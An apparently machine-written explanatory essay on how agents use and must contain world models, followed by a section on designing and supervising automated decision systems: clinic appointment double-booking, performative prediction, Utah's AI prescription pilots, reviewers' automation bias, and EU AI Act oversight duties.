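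Testing candidates mentally first can reduce the number of real trials. Suppose one candidate in a hundred is good, so a searcher needs 100 real trials on average to find one. Now suppose the searcher imagines each candidate first and rejects 90% of the bad ones, but also mistakenly rejects 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 9 good and 99 bad ones remain, so the searcher needs only 12 real trials on average. The searcher still makes many errors, but the imagined ones cause no physical damage.

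*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. It describes a language model trained to predict how an agent's surroundings will respond to each action. Developers can use the model as a simulator.

### When the model is wrong

If a searcher's world model rules out every good candidate, thinking longer won't help. Some of Edison's critics had this problem. The British physicist John Tyndall thought that arc lamps, which make a blinding spark between two electrodes, would probably always be the most economical electric light. Henry Morton, president of the Stevens Institute of Technology, called Edison's lamp a "conspicuous failure" and believed that connecting more bulbs would inevitably waste a lot of electricity. Works in Progress reports that Edison had 84 bulbs lit when he read Morton's letter.

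Small errors also add up over a long plan. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, a plan of 20 steps will go entirely as predicted only 36% of the time. Comparing more plans may make matters worse, because the best-looking plan may score highest due to a flaw in the model, as with the robot and the soda. A sensible precaution is to check what actually happened after each step and revise the plan.

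### The world as its own model

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks went further and claimed that the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises his view as the claim that all intelligent behaviour can come from repeated sensing and acting, without explicitly representing the world. For example, a robot that turns away whenever it bumps into something can clean a room without a map. If someone moves a chair, the robot has no outdated map to mislead it.

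Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether an agent can achieve long and varied goals without a world model. By their definition, a world model must give roughly the right probability for every result of every action. This is stricter than the definition Ashby and Roger Conant used in 1970, when they claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Under their theorem, even a rule that prescribes the same action in every situation would count as a model.

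### What a capable agent must contain

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, in which each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability P. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has a failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof works out P from the agent's choices. The simplest illustration comes from a later version in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026). Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes. We ask a perfect agent to choose between two goals: the door opens on the next push, or it stays shut for the next three. Three failures have a probability of 0.7³, or 34%, so the agent chooses the second goal. If the second goal requires four failures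 instead, its probability is 24%, and the agent chooses the first. From these two choices alone, we can calculate that the door opens on between 28% and 32% of pushes.

The original proof uses goals about how often a result occurs in a long series of attempts. It shows that the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The largest possible error shrinks as the agent manages longer goals or fails less often. For P = ½ and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 when n = 51 and 0.01 when n = 5,001. If the agent does only half as well as the best possible one, the largest possible error at n = 51 rises to 0.14. Even an unreliable agent must therefore contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

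An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no such model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If it prefers the left-hand door to the right-hand one, their chances of opening could be 2% and 1%, or 99% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that even if the agent always chooses perfectly, no limits on any of the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. Thorndike's cats could manage without a model because opening the door took one simple act. The theorem is also compatible with the wheel experiment, because the students pursued a single goal.

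The formula allows large errors about rare events. If an accident has a probability of one in 1,000 and n = 51, the limit on the error is about 0.006, or six times the probability. A capable agent could therefore treat the accident as impossible. The theorem also assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other, so no failure is final.

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated an environment with 20 states and five actions, and trained agents on records of random actions in it. Agents trained on longer records achieved longer goals, and their choices yielded more accurate models of the environment. The models' error fell at about the rate the formula suggests, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

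### Agents that cannot see everything

The 2025 theorem covers environments with random results, but it assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world and never chooses at random. Cifuentes removed both assumptions, but the result requires the agent's failure rate to be below one half, because an agent that chose between two goals by tossing a coin could do half as well as the best agent without revealing anything.

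The new result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals describe the true state of the world, regardless of what the agent can see, and have no deadline. The agent has to work out which goal is more likely to succeed, but after its first move it can wander at random and may achieve the goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if goals described only what the agent observes, a blind agent would not need a model, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to what an agent with limited perception, such as a robot in fog, must know.

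Two papers from June 2026 deal with other limits. *World Models in Pieces* argues that an agent can't be good at everything in a world much larger than itself, so it needs an accurate model only of the parts that matter to its goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers agents that aren't told what their task is and have to infer it from experience. These agents must then keep their knowledge of the world in their memory of what has happened.

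### Where the model comes from

The theorem applies regardless of how the agent was trained. The agent may have acquired its model by trial and error, or its designers may have built the model in or copied it from another agent.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. A table that listed the right action for every goal and situation would contain a world model in this sense, even though looking up an action doesn't require predicting its results. In principle, the table could be filled in by trial and error, but the number of possible goals grows so quickly with their length that this would soon be infeasible. The theorem therefore contradicts Brooks only if he meant that an agent can achieve long and varied goals without containing information about the results of its actions. Developers can still leave out an explicit model without contradicting the theorem,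 because the agent may acquire an implicit one during training.

Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, would trace even a built-in model back to luck or earlier selection, much as Cziko does. But they use "selection" so broadly that it includes gravel collecting at the edge of a road, where car tyres no longer disturb it.

For an inventor, being able to copy knowledge matters more than where it first came from. The agents in the DeepMind experiment learned from random actions, but another agent could use the recovered model to plan for new goals without repeating those actions. Edison likewise used Ohm's law, then half a century old, without repeating Ohm's measurements.

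## Designing and supervising automated decision systems

A hospital can buy software that already contains a model of how patients behave. But its own patients may behave differently, so it may prefer software that keeps learning by acting, observing the results and adjusting. The hospital then has to decide how much trial and error to allow, and who will bear the risk of errors.

### Designing an appointment system

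A hypothetical clinic sees patients in 20-minute slots and makes 400 appointments a week. One patient in five doesn't turn up, which leaves the doctor idle. The clinic installs a system that predicts how likely each patient is to miss an appointment and can book two patients into the same slot. If both come, one of them has to wait.

The designers start by limiting what the system may try. It can put one or two patients in a slot, but never three, and it can't cancel or move an appointment. This keeps the harm from any one mistake small. It also means the system will never try evening appointments, for example, even if they would solve most of the problem.

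They also have to choose what to score it on. If each patient misses with probability m, a slot with one patient is wasted with probability m, and a slot with two is wasted with probability m². Double-booking therefore saves m(1 − m) of a slot on average. Both patients come with probability (1 − m)², and then one of them waits for a whole slot. If a minute of a patient's time counts w times as much as a minute of the doctor's, double-booking is worthwhile when

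m/(1 − m) > w.

If the doctor's and the patient's time count equally, a clinic's scheduling system should double-book only patients who are more likely to miss their appointment than to come. If the patient's time counts a quarter as much as the doctor's, the system should double-book anyone with more than a 20% chance of missing. These thresholds ignore delays that carry over into later slots. If the clinic scores the system only on how many patients the doctor sees, it gives patients' time no weight, and the system will double-book everyone. The clinic can't learn the right weight from its records, because the weight is a judgement about whose time matters. Even with a fair weight, the score is only a proxy for good care, since it leaves out whether patients get better.

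Designers also have to decide how much the system should explore. Waiting may make patients less likely to come back, but the clinic sees only how each patient behaved after the booking the system chose, much as the bank saw repayments only from people it lent to. To measure the effect of waiting, the system has to book some patients at random. The clinic needs about 1,000 patients in each group to detect a rise in missed appointments from 20% to 25%, by the usual rule for planning A/B tests. This takes about a year if the system randomises a tenth of its bookings and ten weeks if it randomises half, but during those ten weeks half the patients get a booking that ignores all the data the system has on them.

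Some results take longer to arrive than others. The clinic knows the same day who turned up, but if check-ups are three months apart, it won't know until April whether the long waits in January drove people away. A system that retrains every night on that day's attendance will detect empty slots quickly but discouraged patients late. The designers could let it update its predictions weekly but change its booking rule only every three months, though a bad rule would then stay in place for longer.

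The clinic also needs a rule for when to go back to the old way of booking. It could switch back whenever the weekly share of missed appointments exceeds a set limit. The share varies by chance, so a low limit causes false alarms and a high one delays the response to a real problem.

| Limit | False alarms if the true rate stays at 20% | Average time to notice a rise to 24% |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | about one a year | 2 weeks |
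| 26% | about one in 15 years | 6 weeks |

Here the lower limit looks better, because a false alarm means only a week or so of ordinary booking. The choice would be harder if the clinic had dismissed its booking staff and could no longer run the old method.

Finally, the designers reserve some decisions for people. The system is not allowed to remove a patient from the list for missing appointments or delay an urgent referral, because either mistake could do lasting harm. If eight such cases come up each week and each takes a member of staff 15 minutes, the clinic pays for two hours of work a week. The review is worth this small expense if staff assess each case themselves instead of simply agreeing with the system.

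### Predictions that change what they predict

If long waits drive patients away, the appointment system will partly cause the behaviour it predicts. It double-books patients it expects not to show up, some of them leave after a long wait, and the new records make them look even less reliable. Similarly, a lender that charges risky borrowers more interest can push some of them into default. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, analyses what happens when a system repeatedly retrains on data that its own predictions have altered.

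Suppose 10% of patients would miss their appointments if the clinic never double-booked. The higher the predicted rate, the more the system double-books, so each percentage point in the prediction adds ε points to the true rate. Retraining then sets

new prediction = 10% + ε × old prediction.

| Round of training | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 22% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 36% |
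| 4 | 18.8% | 54% |
| 5 | 19.4% | 74% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 99% |

With ε = 0.5, the predictions settle at 20%. They are then exactly right, so checking their accuracy would not reveal that double-booking causes half of the missed appointments. With ε = 1.2, the predictions keep rising until the system predicts that everyone will miss their appointment.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a general condition under which retraining settles:

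ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε is how far the data shift when the model changes a little. γ and β describe the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions. A large γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model. A large β means that a small change in the data strongly affects which way the model should move. If the loss is half the squared error, γ and β are both 1, so retraining settles when ε is below 1, as in the table.

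*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proved that γ/β is also the exact threshold for systems that adjust their models gradually by gradient descent. If the loss is nearly flat around its lowest point, γ is close to zero, and retraining is not guaranteed to settle even when patients hardly react. This is because many models fit about equally well, so a slight change in the data can make a very different one the best. A neural network's loss usually fails the guarantee's condition on γ, but *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) showed that retraining can still settle under somewhat different assumptions about how the population reacts.

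Data that don't react to the model also help. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), if at least a share α of the data is unaffected, the condition loosens to ε < γ/((1 − α)β). Suppose the clinic with ε = 1.2 gets half its records from a sister clinic that never double-books and whose no-show rate is always 10%. The predictions now settle at 25%, but settling doesn't guarantee a useful prediction. The true rates are 40% at the first clinic and 10% at the second, so 25% is wrong for both.

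The theorems also assume that a small change in the model produces a small change in behaviour, which an all-or-nothing rule can violate. Suppose the clinic telephones every patient whose predicted chance of missing an appointment is above 20%, and a call cuts the rate for one group from 25% to 15%. After a round of calls, the recorded rate is 15%, so the system stops calling. The rate then returns to 25%, the calls resume, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. To stop the cycle, the world model has to include the system's own actions. The clinic can do this by recording who got a call and predicting attendance with and without one.

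### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year trial of an AI system that prescribes acne treatment to new patients. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the plan has three stages of review by doctors. Patients of the company, Nolla Health, fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The system then recommends a treatment from a fixed list of creams and gels.

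The state's limits on the system resemble those at the imaginary clinic. The system can't prescribe tablets, and it has to refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office is less willing to test uses of AI where a wrong answer could do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo. Because of these limits, many of the patients who most need a dermatologist get no help from the system.

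The office also uses these pilots to learn whether the state's rules on prescribing should change. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages. Two doctors must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 more, the system prescribes directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a human. The state's description is similar, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third.

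By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without an error would put the error rate below about 3%, and 500 would put it below 0.6%. But the company can move on without a clean record if it has 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Five disagreements in 100 cases would meet the first requirement, but the true disagreement rate could still be about 10%. Some disagreements are harmless, because two good doctors may choose different creams.

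The company's chief medical adviser also told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests are a reason to expect few common errors, though they are the company's own.

If something goes badly wrong, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and doctors go back to approving every prescription. The signed contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from disclaiming legal liability in its terms of service, which gives it a financial reason to look for errors.

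### Harms the reviews could miss

A doctor who reviews a case from the company's file sees the same answers and photographs that the system used, so if a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, the doctor will probably approve the same cream. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) made a similar point about an earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions. Unlike a pharmacist, the system can't measure the blood pressure of someone who asks for more blood pressure tablets.

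Some harms are too rare to show up reliably in a few hundred patients. If a treatment causes a severe reaction in one patient in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that none of the first 500 will have it. Other harms come from the combined effect of many treatments. Heavy use of clindamycin, an antibiotic and one of the approved drugs, can encourage resistant bacteria even if each prescription looks reasonable.

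Patients whose skin becomes sore may also stop using the cream and cancel the subscription without telling anyone about the soreness. The company's weekly check-ins should catch some of these cases, but only if patients answer them.

The third stage adds a sampling problem. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are wrong, a 10% sample has a 59% chance of missing all five.

Utah ran into some of these problems in the Doctronic pilot. Originally, the company could move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total. A group of drugs with only 25 of them would also have moved on, even though 25 prescriptions without an error rule out only error rates above about 12%. The state now requires 250 prescriptions in each group, which, if none contains an error, rules out rates above about 1%.

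The pilot also shows that a system's measured accuracy depends on whose judgment is used as the standard. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the system's renewal decisions, and with 97% after a second doctor had reviewed them. Under a 95% requirement like Nolla's, the system would fail on the first figure and pass on the second.

In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state kept the pilot going and says it has met with the board to work through the board's concerns. After about three months, the office wrote in its note on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

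### How well people catch a machine's errors

The rule of three assumes that reviewers notice every error they see. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues, published in 2025, in which 20 primary care doctors edited 18 AI-written replies to patients' messages. Four of the replies contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors.

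If Utah's reviewers caught 30% of errors, finding none in 100 prescriptions would rule out only error rates above about 10%, and finding none in 500 would rule out those above 2%. Two doctors would together catch 51% if they missed errors independently, but they would probably overlook some of the same ones. Checking a choice of cream may be much easier than checking a letter, so the reviewers' actual catch rate could be higher. The state could measure it by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the doctors' queue.

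Reviewers also need to disagree with the machine in the right cases. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got advice from a system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases whichever system it came from, so although they rejected much of it, they didn't filter out the discrimination. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but didn't remove it. Improving the system therefore did more good than having a person check a biased one.

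A good record can make reviewers less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The ratings were wrong more often than a good system's would be, so the figures don't apply directly to one. But in a staged pilot, doctors also see the system do well before its supervision is relaxed.

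Working with AI can also make reviewers more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who check debt claims before a court rules against someone who hasn't responded. An AI assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, cut their time by more than a quarter, and reduced their errors about the balance owed by 62%.

The task may explain part of the difference. The court reviewers checked a list of specific requirements, and the assistant cited the relevant passages. Biro's doctors had to notice that something was wrong in a fluent draft. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in AI reviewers of medical notes. They were fairly good at telling a correct note from one with an added or altered fact, but little better than chance when a fact was missing. They did better when they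 first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the two versions of this method still flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions.

Reviewers can't correct a case they never see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a small study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs the system sends to people. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated AI-assisted review for the main American food assistance programme. It assumed that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that people correct 80% of the flagged ones, so 64% get fixed. If AI flagged only 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions would meet their target for payment errors when people review only flagged cases, compared with 25 when they also carry out ordinary reviews. Although these results depend on the simulation's assumptions,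 they support keeping some checks that don't rely on AI.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways to keep reviewers from approving everything. Reviewers can record their own judgement before seeing the system's, and explain why they agree as well as why they disagree. Their organization can give them enough time to think and have someone else audit a sample of their agreements. Most of these measures take time that automation was supposed to save, so a clinic could reserve them for decisions that are hard to reverse and let the system double-book appointments without review.

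### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or decide who is treated first in an emergency. A system that only double-books routine appointments would probably not count as high-risk.

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. They have to understand its limits, watch for signs of trouble, and be able to ignore or reverse its decisions and to stop it. The article also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an organisation could appoint well-trained people and still not know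 whether they catch any.

Article 72 of the Act also requires a system's supplier to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as the system is in use. Under Article 73, the supplier must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 if someone has died, whereas Utah allows 24 hours. Article 15 addresses performative prediction, without using the term, by requiring developers of systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later inputs.

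Most of these duties do not apply yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts.

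Until then, people in the EU have some protection under its data protection law, the GDPR. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Where it allows such decisions, it usually gives the person a right to human intervention. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender therefore can't be sure of avoiding the rule by having an employee sign off on whatever the score suggests.
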